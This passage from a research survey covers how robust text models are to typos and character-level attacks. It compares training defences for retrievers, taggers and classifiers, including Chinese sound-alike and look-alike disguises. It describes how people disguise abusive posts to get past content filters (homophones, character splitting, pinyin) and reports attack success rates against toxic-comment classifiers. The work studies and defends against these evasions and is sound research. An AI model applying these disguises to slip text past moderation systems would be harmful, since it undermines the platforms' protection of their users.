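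These typos are also easier than real typos in general, because Zhuang and Zuccon chose equal numbers of insertions, deletions, swaps and substitutions, the same types of edit used in training. The test therefore shows that training on random edits prepares a retriever for real typos of these types, but it doesn't show the same for spellings like "nite".

Correcting queries before retrieval worked much better with a good spell checker. With Bing's, the BERT retriever scored 0.716 on the real mistyped queries, almost the same as on the corrected ones. The same combination scored 0.303 on artificial typos in MS MARCO, compared with 0.263 for self-teaching with CharacterBERT. Bing's checker learned from a huge amount of search data, probably including many of the same typos. A free checker, pyspellchecker, scored about the same as self-teaching with CharacterBERT on the real typos and worse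 on the artificial ones. It also lowered BERT's score on correct MS MARCO queries from 0.325 to 0.276 by changing words that were already right.

A developer without a good spelling corrector has to weigh performance on mistyped queries against performance on correct ones. On the AOL queries, CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored slightly lower than ordinary BERT when there were no typos. It scored higher once about 8% of the queries contained a typo, but the difference was significant only from about 30%.

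### The same penalty for labelling words

In their 2020 study of finding names in news text, Namysl and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. Both methods trained on a clean sentence x and a noisy copy x̃ with random edits:

`augmentation: L(x, y) + α · L(x̃, y)`

`stability training: L(x, y) + α · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )`

The stability term compares the model's probabilities for each word's label. As in self-teaching, the model is trained on the noisy copy to match its own output for the clean one, not the correct labels. The researchers set α to 1.

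Here augmentation did slightly better than stability training. Namysl and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and dataset in English and German. On the misspellings from Belinkov and Bisk's lists, augmentation scored higher in all eight, by 0.6 to 2.9 points of F1. With BERT on English, for example, F1 was 65.7 with clean training, 73.5 with stability training and 75.4 with augmentation. On a second set of misspellings, each method scored higher in some of the comparisons. Namysl and colleagues caution that they chose the settings rather arbitrarily, so tuning might change the order.

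A difference in labels may explain why the penalty helped in search but not here. In name finding, every word has a correct label from a small set, so the model's own probabilities add little. In search, the model compares 128 passages for each query during training, and only one has a positive label, so the clean query's scores add more information about the other 127. No study tests this explanation directly, but it suggests using the penalty mainly where labels are sparse.

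Stability training was slightly better at recognising places and augmentation at organisations, so Namysl and colleagues suggested combining them. Researchers at Chulalongkorn University and the research centre NECTEC in Thailand tried such a combination.

### When the model treats different texts alike

A model can reduce a consistency loss to zero by producing the same output for every text. The ordinary loss on clean text prevents this, because a model that can't distinguish texts can't do its task, but a milder version of the problem can still occur.

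Udomcharoenchaikit, Boonkwan and Vateekul (2022), in *Towards improving the robustness of sequential labeling models against typographical adversarial examples*, trained taggers on clean sentences and copies of them with random errors. They built the taggers on ELMo, a language model that reads characters and predates BERT. They trained some of the taggers with an added penalty on the squared distance between the vectors for a clean sentence and its misspelled copy. Each vector is the average of the sentence's word vectors, scaled to length 1.

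The penalty brought the two vectors closer together, but it did the same to unrelated sentences. The researchers therefore tried a triplet loss, which also uses a random other sentence, with vector z_r:

`L = max( 0, ‖z_c − z_p‖² − ‖z_c − z_r‖² + 0.2 )`

This is zero only if the misspelled copy is closer to the clean sentence than the random one is, by a margin of at least 0.2. The table gives the results for finding names in English. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and F1 is for text with a random insertion in every longer word:

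| Training | Similarity, clean and misspelled | Similarity, clean and random | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 0.77 | 0.59 | 52.2 |
| Random errors added | 0.75 | 0.54 | 80.2 |
| Random errors and pair penalty | 0.85 | 0.81 | 79.3 |
| Random errors and triplet loss | 0.71 | 0.29 | 79.8 |

With the pair penalty, a sentence was almost as similar to a random sentence as to its own misspelled copy. The triplet loss clearly separated the misspelled copy from the random sentence, but neither method improved the F1 score. Training on random errors alone produced nearly all of the robustness.

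The triplet loss probably had little left to change because, after training on random errors alone, the model already met the triplet condition for a typical sentence. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity. Using the average squared distances for names, the loss calculation gives 0.500 − 0.915 + 0.2 = −0.215, which counts as zero.

In chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases), the same calculation gives −0.020, much closer to the limit. Chunking was also the only task where the triplet loss helped, raising F1 from 83.8 to 84.6 on random insertions and from 78.9 to 80.6 on insertions chosen by gradient. This explanation is incomplete, because the pair penalty also helped a little in chunking. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues point out that a phrase can take up much of a sentence, so a constraint on whole sentences may suit chunking better.

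None of these methods clearly helped on natural misspellings. In German sentences with about 4% of the words misspelled, part-of-speech taggers scored about 98.2 with or without noisy training, which left little room for improvement. On 41 Thai tweets, scores ranged from 68.8 to 69.3, and the differences were not significant.

### Keeping similar queries apart

In search, the risk is that the model learns to ignore spelling differences that matter. In Zhuang and Zuccon's examples, a random substitution turns "search typo" into "search type", and "apple" becomes "apply". Self-teaching then trains the model to rank passages for the altered query as if the user had meant the original. Correct training queries containing "type" or "apply" counteract this, but a rare name or product code may not appear in any correct training query. The average score on correct queries didn't fall significantly,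 but an average over thousands of queries could hide a problem with a few rare words. One precaution would be to reject edits that create another real word, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did when training CLIP.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to keep queries apart through the training loss. Their method, dual self-teaching, also takes each passage and computes how its score is distributed over the queries in the batch. The loss has four parts:

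`L = (1 − β) · [ (1 − γ) · CE_P + γ · CE_Q ] + β · [ (1 − σ) · KL_P + σ · KL_Q ]`

CE_P is the ordinary loss for finding the right passage for a correctly spelled query, and CE_Q is the loss for finding the right query for a passage. KL_P and KL_Q penalize the model when a misspelling changes its probability distributions over passages and queries, respectively. The weights β, γ and σ balance these terms. A model that gives two different queries nearly the same vector will have a high CE_Q, because both queries score about the same against the passage.

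With BERT, dual self-teaching raised the MRR on artificial typos to 0.260, from 0.237 under self-teaching. About half of the gain came from using 40 misspelled copies of each query instead of one, which alone gave 0.249, and the two query-side terms added the rest. Twenty copies worked as well as 40 on misspelled queries and cut training time from 31 hours to 23. On the real AOL typos, dual self-teaching scored 0.432 with BERT and 0.529 with CharacterBERT, better than any other method in the study. These are the clearest results in favour of a consistency loss, though they depend partly on a term that keeps different queries apart.

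### Newer retrievers

Many current retrievers use large language models instead of BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that these retrievers handle typos better than BERT-type models but still have trouble when a query uses synonyms. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust.

*Lost in Decoding?* (2026) reports that misspellings still lowered the scores of recent dense retrievers on MS MARCO by about 18% to 26%, compared with 44% for TAS-B, an older BERT-type model. In Zhuang and Zuccon's tests, BERT lost 31% after self-teaching and CharacterBERT lost 19%. The studies may have used different typos, but newer retrievers seem about as robust as older models trained on misspelled queries.

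The damage can carry over to systems that retrieve passages and have a language model answer from them. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested one such system, which used the dense retriever Contriever and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Spelling errors lowered its accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on one set of questions and from 27.6% to 17.6% on another. Both components received the typos, so the retriever may be responsible for only part of the loss.

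Li and colleagues also looked for properties that predict robustness. The clearest predictor was how evenly a retriever's vectors spread out in different directions, which fits the idea that a model should keep different texts apart. But adding a training term to spread the vectors more evenly did not consistently improve robustness. Similarly, in name finding, the triplet loss separated the sentences without making the tagger more accurate.

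## Training on some kinds of edit and testing on others

Most of the defences described so far were tested on the same kinds of edit used in training. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, assembled a wider set of ten character attacks, called Zéroe, then trained a model on some of them and tested it on another. The model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text.

### Ten attacks

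Each attack changes about 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, depending on the severity. For keyboard slips, inserted marks and look-alikes, the same percentage also sets the chance that each character in a chosen word changes, so these attacks get worse much faster than the others as severity rises.

The table shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on clean text. The task is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model scored 90.4% on clean text, and guessing would score about 33%.

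| Attack | Example | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | harmless → hmarsels | 67.7 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Full shuffle | attacks → tstkaac | 70.4 | 45.7 | 38.4 |
| Inserted marks | harmless → h}ar}m}less | 76.0 | 52.3 | 34.7 |
| Dropped vowels | harmless → hrmlss | 72.2 | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Missing last letter | harmless → harmles | 79.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Joined words | attacks are → attacksare | 86.1 | 77.5 | 69.1 |
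| Keyboard slips | attacks → attaxks | 76.9 | 60.2 | 44.2 |
| Natural misspellings | attacks → attacs | 78.4 | 65.6 | 56.3 |
| Phonetic respelling | attacks → attaks | 87.4 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Visual look-alikes | are → āre | 53.1 | 35.3 | 34.4 |

Inserted marks and look-alikes were also the most harmful attacks in the other two tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, heavy use of inserted marks lowered accuracy from about 97% to 18%. In toxic comment detection, heavy use of look-alikes lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.48, when random guessing would score 0.5.

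The damage rose roughly in line with the number of characters changed, so the ranking is weaker evidence about the kinds of edit than it seems. The phonetic attack did little harm partly because many of its respellings were identical to the original word. Keller and colleagues found the attack too weak and wrote a stronger one for their own tests.

### Leaving out the tested attack

Eger and Benz then trained RoBERTa either on the attack used in the test or on an equal mixture of all the other attacks. These are the accuracies with about half of the words attacked. There are no tagging results for joined words, because a joined word has no single correct tag. Two inference results are also missing from the paper.

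| Attack | Tagging: clean training | Other attacks | Same attack | Inference: clean training | Other attacks | Same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | 70.5 | 75.9 | 87.2 | 53.4 | 69.1 | – |
| Full shuffle | 58.1 | 63.5 | 75.7 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 78.6 |
| Inserted marks | 46.9 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 52.3 | 74.9 | 82.6 |
| Dropped vowels | 61.5 | 64.4 | 89.2 | 51.6 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Missing last letter | 77.4 | 81.2 | 93.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 87.5 |
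| Joined words | – | – | – | 77.5 | 76.9 | 87.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 62.4 | 68.6 | 73.5 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 83.0 |
| Natural misspellings | 65.4 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 85.5 |
| Phonetic respelling | 89.1 | 87.8 | 94.4 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Visual look-alikes | 48.1 | 58.9 | 66.6 | 35.3 | 48.8 | – |

On the inference task, training on the other attacks recovered between a quarter and 60% of the lost accuracy for every attack except joined words. Accuracy improved most on inserted marks. On joined words, it fell slightly at this severity and from 69.1% to 62.8% at the highest severity.

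Tagging recovered much less of its lost accuracy, at most 22%, and did slightly worse on phonetic respellings. With marks inserted in 80% of the words, training on the other attacks raised tagging accuracy only from 18% to 19%, while training on inserted marks raised it to 81%. A tagger has to label every word, so it can't skip the unreadable ones as an inference model sometimes can. It also had only 13,000 training sentences, compared with 550,000 examples for inference.

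Training on the other nine attacks recovered 30% of the loss that natural misspellings caused in inference. Training on keyboard slips alone did slightly better than training on the whole mixture, reaching 74.3%. Keyboard slips had not helped in Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, but almost every long word in that training data had an error. Eger and Benz mixed all three severities, which left many words intact.

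Toxic-comment detection seems to show transfer for almost every attack, but some of that transfer is not real. Training on noise also raised the score on clean comments from 0.93 to about 0.96, so a gain of 0.03 or 0.04 under attack may be unrelated to robustness.

### Shared edit types and shared characters

Eger and Benz also trained models on each attack alone and tested them on each of the others, so their results can be used to check what two attacks must have in common for training on one to help against the other.

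A shared edit type is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. In inference at the highest severity, training on dropped vowels raised accuracy on missing last letters only from 72.0% to 75.1%, although both attacks delete letters. Training on keyboard slips, which delete nothing, raised it to 83.8%, and training on inserted marks raised it to 82.5%. In tagging, training on inner shuffles did not help with full shuffles (58.0%, against 58.1% without it), although training on full shuffles did help with inner ones. Belinkov and Bisk saw the same asymmetry.

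Training can help against an attack even if it doesn't include the characters that the attacker uses, at least for RoBERTa, whose tokenizer can break any unfamiliar symbol into bytes in its vocabulary. Look-alikes are the obvious test, because most of them appear in none of the other attacks. In toxic-comment detection under heavy use of look-alikes, a model trained on clean text scored 0.48, while one trained on full shuffles, which contain only the original letters, scored 0.70. In inference, training on inserted marks raised accuracy under mild look-alike attacks from 53.1% to 72.3%.

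A model with a fixed alphabet may well behave differently. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser can represent only 66 characters, and when Keller and colleagues tested it on Zéroe's attacks at equal severity, it restored sentences worst under look-alikes. Its score for similarity of meaning was 0.26 on look-alikes and 0.42 on keyboard slips, which it had trained on. It scored nearly as low on full shuffles, at 0.28, so missing characters are probably not the only reason for its poor results.

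Characters also matter more when a program has to restore the exact text. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) trained the same byte-reading corrector on two kinds of noise. The corrector increased the errors in scanned text by 7% when trained on random noise, but reduced them by 15% when trained on look-alike letter substitutions, the kind of mistake the scans contained.

### Damage to tokenization

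Training on one attack might also help against another because both change the tokenizer's output in similar ways. This would explain why training on the other attacks didn't help with joined words. Eger and Benz suggest that RoBERTa's tokenizer can still partly separate "attacksare" into its two words, whereas most of the other attacks break words into fragments.

Full shuffles and inserted marks both break words into fragments, but training on one did not reliably help with the other. In tagging, training on shuffles lowered accuracy on inserted marks from 46.9% to 39.1%, and training on inserted marks lowered accuracy on shuffles from 58.1% to 54.0%. In inference, each helped a little with the other. Fragmentation alone therefore doesn't predict transfer, though Eger and Benz did not measure how similar the fragments were. Similar drops in accuracy can't replace that measurement because,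 as *How Perturbations Propagate* points out, two perturbations can change a model's output equally while disrupting different parts of the model.

A model without a subword tokenizer offers a harder test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition*, built a word recogniser that reads characters. They put an error inside every word of more than three letters and measured the percentage of words it recognised:

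| Trained on | Shuffles | Deletions | Insertions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles | 98.8 | 82.6 | 92.2 | 71.4 |
| Deletions | 90.8 | 95.9 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Insertions | 94.8 | 77.3 | 97.2 | 82.9 |
| Substitutions | 91.7 | 88.3 | 81.2 | 90.5 |
| All four, at any position | 96.5 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 91.5 |

The part of the model that reads each word ignores letter order, so a shuffled word is the same input as the correct one. The first row can therefore stand in for training on clean text, which the researchers didn't report. Compared with that row, training on deletions lowered accuracy on insertions by 12 points, and training on insertions lowered accuracy on deletions by 5. Both raised accuracy on substitutions by about 11 points, which makes sense because a substitution removes one letter and adds another. Training on one kind of edit can therefore make a model much worse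 at handling another, even when no tokenizer is involved.

The model trained on the mixture in the last row came within 2.5 points of the specialised models on every kind of error, and slightly beat the one trained on substitutions. Eger and Benz did not train a model on all ten of their attacks, so Zéroe has no equivalent figure.

### What an attack leaves intact

None of the three explanations accounts for the results on its own. Training may instead teach a model to rely on whatever the training errors leave intact, which would help when a new attack leaves the same things intact. Full shuffles and inner shuffles both preserve a word's letters and the spaces around it, and training on full shuffles raised inference accuracy on inner shuffles from 53.4% to 78.8%. Joining words removes the spaces. At the highest severity, training on full shuffles lowered accuracy on joined words from 69.1%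 to 50.9%, while training on keyboard slips raised it to 73.4%. The full shuffles may therefore be why training on the mixture reduced accuracy on joined words.

This account doesn't easily explain why shuffle training made the tagger worse on inserted marks, which leave all the letters in order. The reason might be that some of the inserted marks are spaces, but no experiment has tested spaces separately from the other marks.

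*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) proposes another predictor of robustness: how well a model learns to identify a perturbation. This measure gives each perturbation a single value for a given model. It could help explain why some attacks do more harm than others, but not why the same training helps against one attack and hurts against another.

### Distribution, density and diversity

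Zéroe's attacks differ in several ways at once, which makes any explanation hard to test. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, describe noise by three separate properties:

- The distribution P gives the probability that each position in the text changes.
- The density d is the share of characters that change.
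- The diversity D lists the possible replacements for each character.

To misspell a text of 40 characters with d = 0.2, their program draws eight different positions from P and picks a replacement for each from D, with equal probability. An empty replacement makes a deletion, and a replacement of two characters makes an insertion.

Each model was trained on deletions, keyboard slips, accented letters, invisible characters or a mixture of the four. With a fifth of the characters changed at uniformly random positions, RoBERTa's F1 score on an inference task was between 0.29 and 0.41 after training on clean text and between 0.68 and 0.71 after training on the matching noise. The model trained on the mixture scored 0.68 on mixed noise, close to the scores of models trained and tested on a single kind of edit.

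Each model was trained and tested on the same setting, so these results don't show how models handle unseen edits. With these definitions, a researcher could run a cleaner experiment than Zéroe allows by keeping P and d fixed and changing only D between training and testing. Any drop in performance would then come from the unfamiliar replacements.

Even D doesn't fully determine what is new to a model. Accented letters were the most harmful of the four edits for RoBERTa but the mildest for BERT in a sentiment task. The likely reason, given in *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), is that the common lowercase version of BERT strips accents from its input. An attack that used only accents succeeded on at least 99% of texts against RoBERTa and on at most 13% against BERT.

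### Newer tests and attackers who can choose

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one kind of edit to programming instructions helps with other kinds, using typos, swaps and changes of case. They conclude that training on case changes generalises best. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers one small model and 161 problems. After training on case changes, the model solved 17.3% of the problems with typos and 18.1% of those with swaps, compared with 17.5% and 18.7% after fine-tuning on clean instructions. Training on edited instructions beat clean fine-tuning only when the test edits were case changes, and then by about two problems.

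*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a leave-one-out study, found larger gaps, though with rewritten numbers instead of typos. A model trained on one way of rewriting the numbers in true claims lost 61 points of accuracy when the numbers became ranges. Training on more kinds of rewriting didn't always help. Leaving random replacements out of the training gave the best overall results on true claims.

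All these tests apply an unfamiliar edit at random. Partial transfer protects much less against an attacker who can search for an edit that works. *Perturbations in the Wild* trained BERT on respellings that people had used in online comments, such as "gaarbage" and "ign0rant". This reduced the success rate of an attack using similar respellings from 72% of toxic comments to 41%. When the attacker could also choose from the edits of another attack, TextBugger, the training reduced the success rate only from 82% to 72%. A second defence read only a code for each word's sound. The first attack succeeded on 14% of comments against this defence, but the combined attack succeeded on 86%, more than the 82% against undefended BERT.

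## Chinese and other non-Latin scripts

Random edits work fairly well as training data for English, German and French but badly for Chinese. Changing one letter of an English word usually leaves it recognisable, whereas most of the thousands of Chinese characters stand for a word or a meaningful part of one. Dropping the first character from 精神 ("spirit") leaves 神 ("god"). Replacing a character at random usually introduces an unrelated meaning, so a reader can't tell what the original was.

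*RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) linked each of 7,707 characters to others that sound or look similar, about 28 on average. A program that picked replacements uniformly at random from the whole set would therefore choose a similar character only about once in 270 tries.

### Sound, shape and disguise

Most Chinese users type by sound. They enter pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and a program called an input method lists the words with that pronunciation. Typing "yiyi" brings up 意义 ("meaning"), 异议 ("objection") and many others. A user who picks the wrong one gets a correctly written word that may look nothing like the intended one. People who want to get past a filter use the same confusions on purpose, along with several others:

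| Change | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice from the list | 里程 ("mileage") → 历程 ("course of events") | Both are "licheng" in pinyin |
| Sound-alike disguise | 博彩 ("gambling") → 菠菜 ("spinach") | Both are "bocai" |
| Look-alike | 科比 ("Kobe") → 科此 | 此 ("this") resembles 比 but sounds different |
| Splitting | 炸弹 ("bomb") → 火乍弓单 | The halves of the two characters mean "fire", "suddenly", "bow" and "single" |
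| Conversion to pinyin | 智障 ("idiot") → zhi zhang | The writer can then misspell the Latin letters too |

In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) examined abusive and pornographic posts that people had disguised. Over 98% fitted one of six types: the last four in the table, inserted symbols, and traditional characters in place of simplified ones. Inserted symbols and pinyin were the most common.

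### Training on random homophones

In *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected errors by having people retype existing test questions with pinyin input. The typists had to maintain about 40 characters per minute and couldn't correct anything, so the error rate of about 18% of characters is probably higher than in ordinary typing. In a sample of 240 errors, 56% came from choosing the wrong word and 44% from entering the wrong pinyin. Some typists entered only initials. One typed "yjl" for 要尽力 ("must do one's best") and got 药剂量 ("drug dosage"). Other people, with various regional accents, read the questions aloud to a speech recogniser.

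Si and colleagues then doubled the training data with copies in which a program had replaced random characters with homophones. One task was to decide whether two customer questions meant the same thing. The table gives the accuracy of a Chinese RoBERTa model, separately for pairs that did and didn't match:

| Test text | Matching pairs, clean training | Matching pairs, homophones added | Other pairs, clean training | Other pairs, homophones added |
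|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.9% | 76.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Typed | 42.8% | 48.3% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Spoken | 27.8% | 39.8% | 87.8% | 78.3% |

The model had learned to treat shared characters as a sign of shared meaning. Errors reduce the overlap, so it answers "different" more often, which lowers accuracy on matching pairs and raises it on non-matching pairs. Much of the gain on matching pairs seems to come from the model answering "same" more often, though Si and colleagues treat it as a sign of robustness. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on typed text and 1.2 on spoken text. A second model, MacBERT, gained 1.3 and 3.3 points.

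On a reading-comprehension task, the training lowered RoBERTa's score from 60.8% to 53.0% on typed questions and from 69.8% to 59.3% on clean ones.

Random homophones may also be poor imitations of real errors. People who compared them with the typed errors judged the typed ones more plausible 87.5% of the time. The program changes one character at a time, so it can turn 生产 ("produce") into 升产, which isn't a word. An input method mostly offers whole words, so a typist is more likely to get both characters wrong.

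### Giving the model the pronunciation

A model that knows how each word sounds has less to learn from noisy training. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Joint Textual and Phonetic Embedding*, built a Chinese-to-English translation model that represents each word as

`0.05 · (vector for the word) + 0.95 · (average vector for its pinyin syllables)`

Homophones get nearly the same representation, and the small contribution from the written word still tells them apart. The researchers trained this model and an ordinary one on two million sentence pairs, with and without another 800,000 pairs in which random words had become homophones. In the test, each word that had a homophone changed with a probability of 10% or 20%. These are the BLEU scores:

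| Model | Clean | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 45.97 | 41.33 | 37.11 |
| Words only, trained with homophones | 43.94 | 42.61 | 41.33 |
| Words and sounds | 48.91 | 45.71 | 42.66 |
| Words and sounds, trained with homophones | 48.06 | 47.37 | 46.47 |

At the higher noise level, noisy training recovered 48% of the score that the ordinary model lost. Adding the characters' pronunciations without noisy training did slightly better, and combining the two methods scored higher on noisy text than the ordinary model did on clean text. The training and test errors came from the same kind of random replacement, so the gain on errors that people make may be smaller. Adding pronunciations also improved translation of clean text by almost three points, but Liu and colleagues could not establish why.

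*Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021) includes a tokenizer that converts text to pinyin before splitting it into tokens, so all homophones reach the model as the same input. When 37.5% of the characters in news headlines were replaced with homophones, the accuracy of a character-based BERT fell from 64.1% to 25.2%, while the pinyin model stayed at 63.3%. Like the shared codes that Jones and colleagues built for English, this tokenizer protects only against the errors it was designed for. Writing the similar-looking 此 for 比 still changes the input, and so does typing the wrong pinyin.

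In *Modeling Homophone Noise for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2020) convert only the characters suspected of being errors into syllables. They report better translations of both noisy and clean text.

In READIN, a pinyin-based tokenizer that kept homophones distinct also made noisy training more useful. With this tokenizer, adding random homophones to the training data raised accuracy on matching pairs from 50.9% to 54.2% for typed text and from 45.2% to 52.9% for spoken text. With an ordinary tokenizer, the same training made no difference on typed text and lowered accuracy on clean text by six points. The comparison covers only matching pairs, so the models may again have become more likely to answer "same".

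### TextShield

TextShield puts a trained corrector in front of a classifier that receives both the sound and the shape of each character. A post goes through three steps:

1. A translation model rewrites disguised Chinese as plain Chinese.
2. The program gives each remaining character three vectors. One reflects the characters that usually appear around it, one comes from a small network that reads a 24-by-24-pixel picture of it, and one represents its pinyin.
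3. The classifier combines the vectors and labels the post as toxic or normal.

To train the translation model, Li and colleagues made two million pairs of disguised and original texts for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography. They adapted TextBugger, a black-box attack, to find the words that most affect a classifier's confidence, try the six types of disguise on them, and keep the version that lowers that confidence most. The classifier itself needed no disguised text in its training.

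The table shows the results for one classifier on abuse detection. The middle column gives the share of real abusive posts that it caught when the post had one disguised word. For the last column, TextBugger attacked the whole system, including any corrector, and could change up to four words:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary posts | Disguised posts caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
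| None | 88% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector, a free corrector | 84% | 49.1% | 83.0% |
| Baidu's commercial corrector | 85% | 49.8% | 78.6% |
| Sound and shape vectors | 87% | 71.4% | 62.2% |
| Trained corrector | 87% | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Trained corrector and vectors | 88% | 92.2% | 21.9% |

The trained corrector accounts for most of the improvement, and the vectors add a good deal more. Ordinary correctors barely helped. An English misspelling is often easy to spot because it isn't in any dictionary, but a wrong Chinese character is still a valid character, and Chinese has no spaces between words. Pycorrector also changed words that were already right, which made the disguised posts slightly less like their originals.

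The trained corrector repaired more than 60% of the inserted symbols but fewer than 20% of the sound-alike substitutions in abusive posts. The full system can still catch these posts, because restoring one or two disguised words may be enough and the pinyin vectors help with the rest. Misspelled pinyin such as "zhi zhnag" remained a weak point because each syllable has many possible variants.

The real posts are the best evidence here because people disguised them without knowing about this defence. But nearly all their disguises belong to the six types in the training data. TextShield therefore shows that a corrector can learn common disguises from artificial examples, but it does not show how well the corrector would handle a new type.

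### RoChBert

RoChBert adds similar information to an existing BERT model. It uses a graph with about 33,000 links between characters that sound alike and 81,000 between characters that look alike. An algorithm turns the graph into one vector per character, so characters with similar links get similar vectors. These vectors stay fixed during fine-tuning, while extra layers learn to combine them with BERT's output.

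The altered training texts come from attacks on the classifier. An attack replaces important words with versions built from similar characters, one word at a time, until the classifier makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues keep every intermediate version, whereas ordinary augmentation would keep only the final text. An attack that needs four replacements therefore produces four training texts, from mildly to heavily altered. For hotel and product reviews, they needed to run TextBugger on only 17% of the original training texts to get enough examples. They make the altered texts once, before the final training, so the edits don't adapt to the model's changing weaknesses as Charmer's did.

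They then ran new attacks on the trained models. The success rates below are for TextBugger when it could change up to 20% of the characters:

| Task | Clean accuracy, BERT | Clean accuracy, RoChBert | Attack success, BERT | Attack success, RoChBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and product reviews | 95.3% | 95.8% | 69.3% | 34.9% |
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 92.8% | 60.2% | 29.2% |
| News topics | 98.1% | 98.0% | 43.2% | 9.1% |
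| Sentence inference | 71.6% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 24.2% |

The defence worked best on news, and accuracy on clean text held steady except on inference, where it fell four points. This could be because a changed character may alter whether one sentence follows from the other, while the training text keeps its old label.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on film reviews. Augmentation alone lowered the attack success rate from 60.2% to 48.0%, and the graph alone to 50.3%. Joining the graph vectors to BERT's output and adding augmentation lowered it to 19.4%, compared with 29.2% for the full system. But when the attacker could change any number of characters, this simple combination failed on 73.2% of texts and the full system on 36.4%. The full system's extra layers seem to help mainly against heavy attacks.

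The researchers also trained with TextBugger's texts and tested against PWWS, which they call an unknown attack. PWWS's success rate on hotel and product reviews fell from 67.7% to 28.1%, about as low as after training on PWWS itself. The two attacks choose which words to change in different ways, but both replace characters with similar-sounding and similar-looking ones, so the result shows transfer between search methods when the kinds of edit stay the same.

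Zhang and colleagues left out splitting and symbol insertion, arguing that simple rules can filter them. The graph also contains no Latin letters, so it does not directly help with pinyin. The tests therefore omit the two disguises that Li and colleagues found most often in real posts.

### Disguised text in pretraining

*RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on disguised text before it learns any particular task. A program alters about 15% of a sentence's characters, the most it could change without making the text hard for people to read. It chooses informative words more often and uses nine kinds of edit, including sound-alikes, look-alikes, splits, pinyin and synonyms. After each edit to a character, it stops with probability 0.7, so 70% of the chosen characters get one edit, 21% get two and 9% get more. For example, two edits change Kobe's name in Chinese first to "kebi"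 and then to "keb1".

During pretraining, the model learns to give a sentence and its altered copy similar vectors, and to keep those vectors far from the vectors of other sentences. It is also trained on ordinary word prediction, and its input includes the sound and shape of each character.

On sentiment classification, RoCBert scored 91.5% on clean text and 68.4% under Argot, an attack designed for Chinese. The best of five other Chinese models of the same size scored 47.8% under that attack. None of the models had trained on attacked reviews, so the benefit of pretraining on altered text carried over to a task RoCBert learned from clean examples. But RoCBert had seen the same general kinds of edit before, and the other models mostly had not.

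RoCBert's advantage nearly disappeared on toxic messages that people had written, about 90% of them disguised. It classified 87.1% of the test messages correctly, compared with 85.9% for the next best model of its size, a difference of about five messages out of roughly 400. For this test, all the models had been fine-tuned on real disguised messages, which apparently taught them most of what they needed to classify such messages.

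### From sound-alikes to look-alikes

None of these experiments trains a model on sound-alikes and tests it on look-alikes alone. Both kinds of error in READIN come from pronunciation, while TextShield, RoChBert and RoCBert train on sound and shape edits together. Su and colleagues removed shape and sound information separately from a small version of RoCBert. Under the Argot attack, its accuracy on news headlines fell from 44.6% to 41.9% without shapes and to 42.1% without sounds. The two kinds of information seem to complement each other, but the training edits stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer between sound and shape edits.

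Training on sound-alikes probably helps somewhat with look-alikes, because some character pairs are both. For example, 赌 ("gamble") and 堵 ("block") share their right-hand part and are both pronounced "du". But in RoChBert's graph, the sound links and shape links add up to only about 4,300 more than the total number of links, which suggests that about 4% of the links are of both kinds. Most look-alikes would therefore be new to a model trained only on sound-alikes.

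English models can sometimes use the intact letters around an unfamiliar symbol. Most Chinese BERT models read each character as a single unit, so they can't recognise a familiar part inside an unfamiliar character. Training on sound-alikes might still teach such a model to rely more on context. Researchers could easily test this with RoChBert's graph by drawing training edits only from sound links and test edits only from shape links.

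All these defences predate the current generation of language models. Sperduti and Moreo note a lack of new methods for handling misspellings since large language models arrived, and think the cost of experiments is the likely reason.

### Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Japanese

Other scripts raise different problems for a program that edits one stored character at a time:

| Script | Example of a natural confusion | Problem with uniform random edits |
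|---|---|---|
| Arabic | عرب ("Arabs") and غرب ("west") differ by one dot | Most random substitutions change the whole letter shape. Deleting a short-vowel mark usually isn't an error, since writers normally omit these marks |
| Devanagari (Hindi) | दिन ("day") and दीन ("poor") differ in one vowel sign | An edit can leave a vowel sign with no consonant to attach to |
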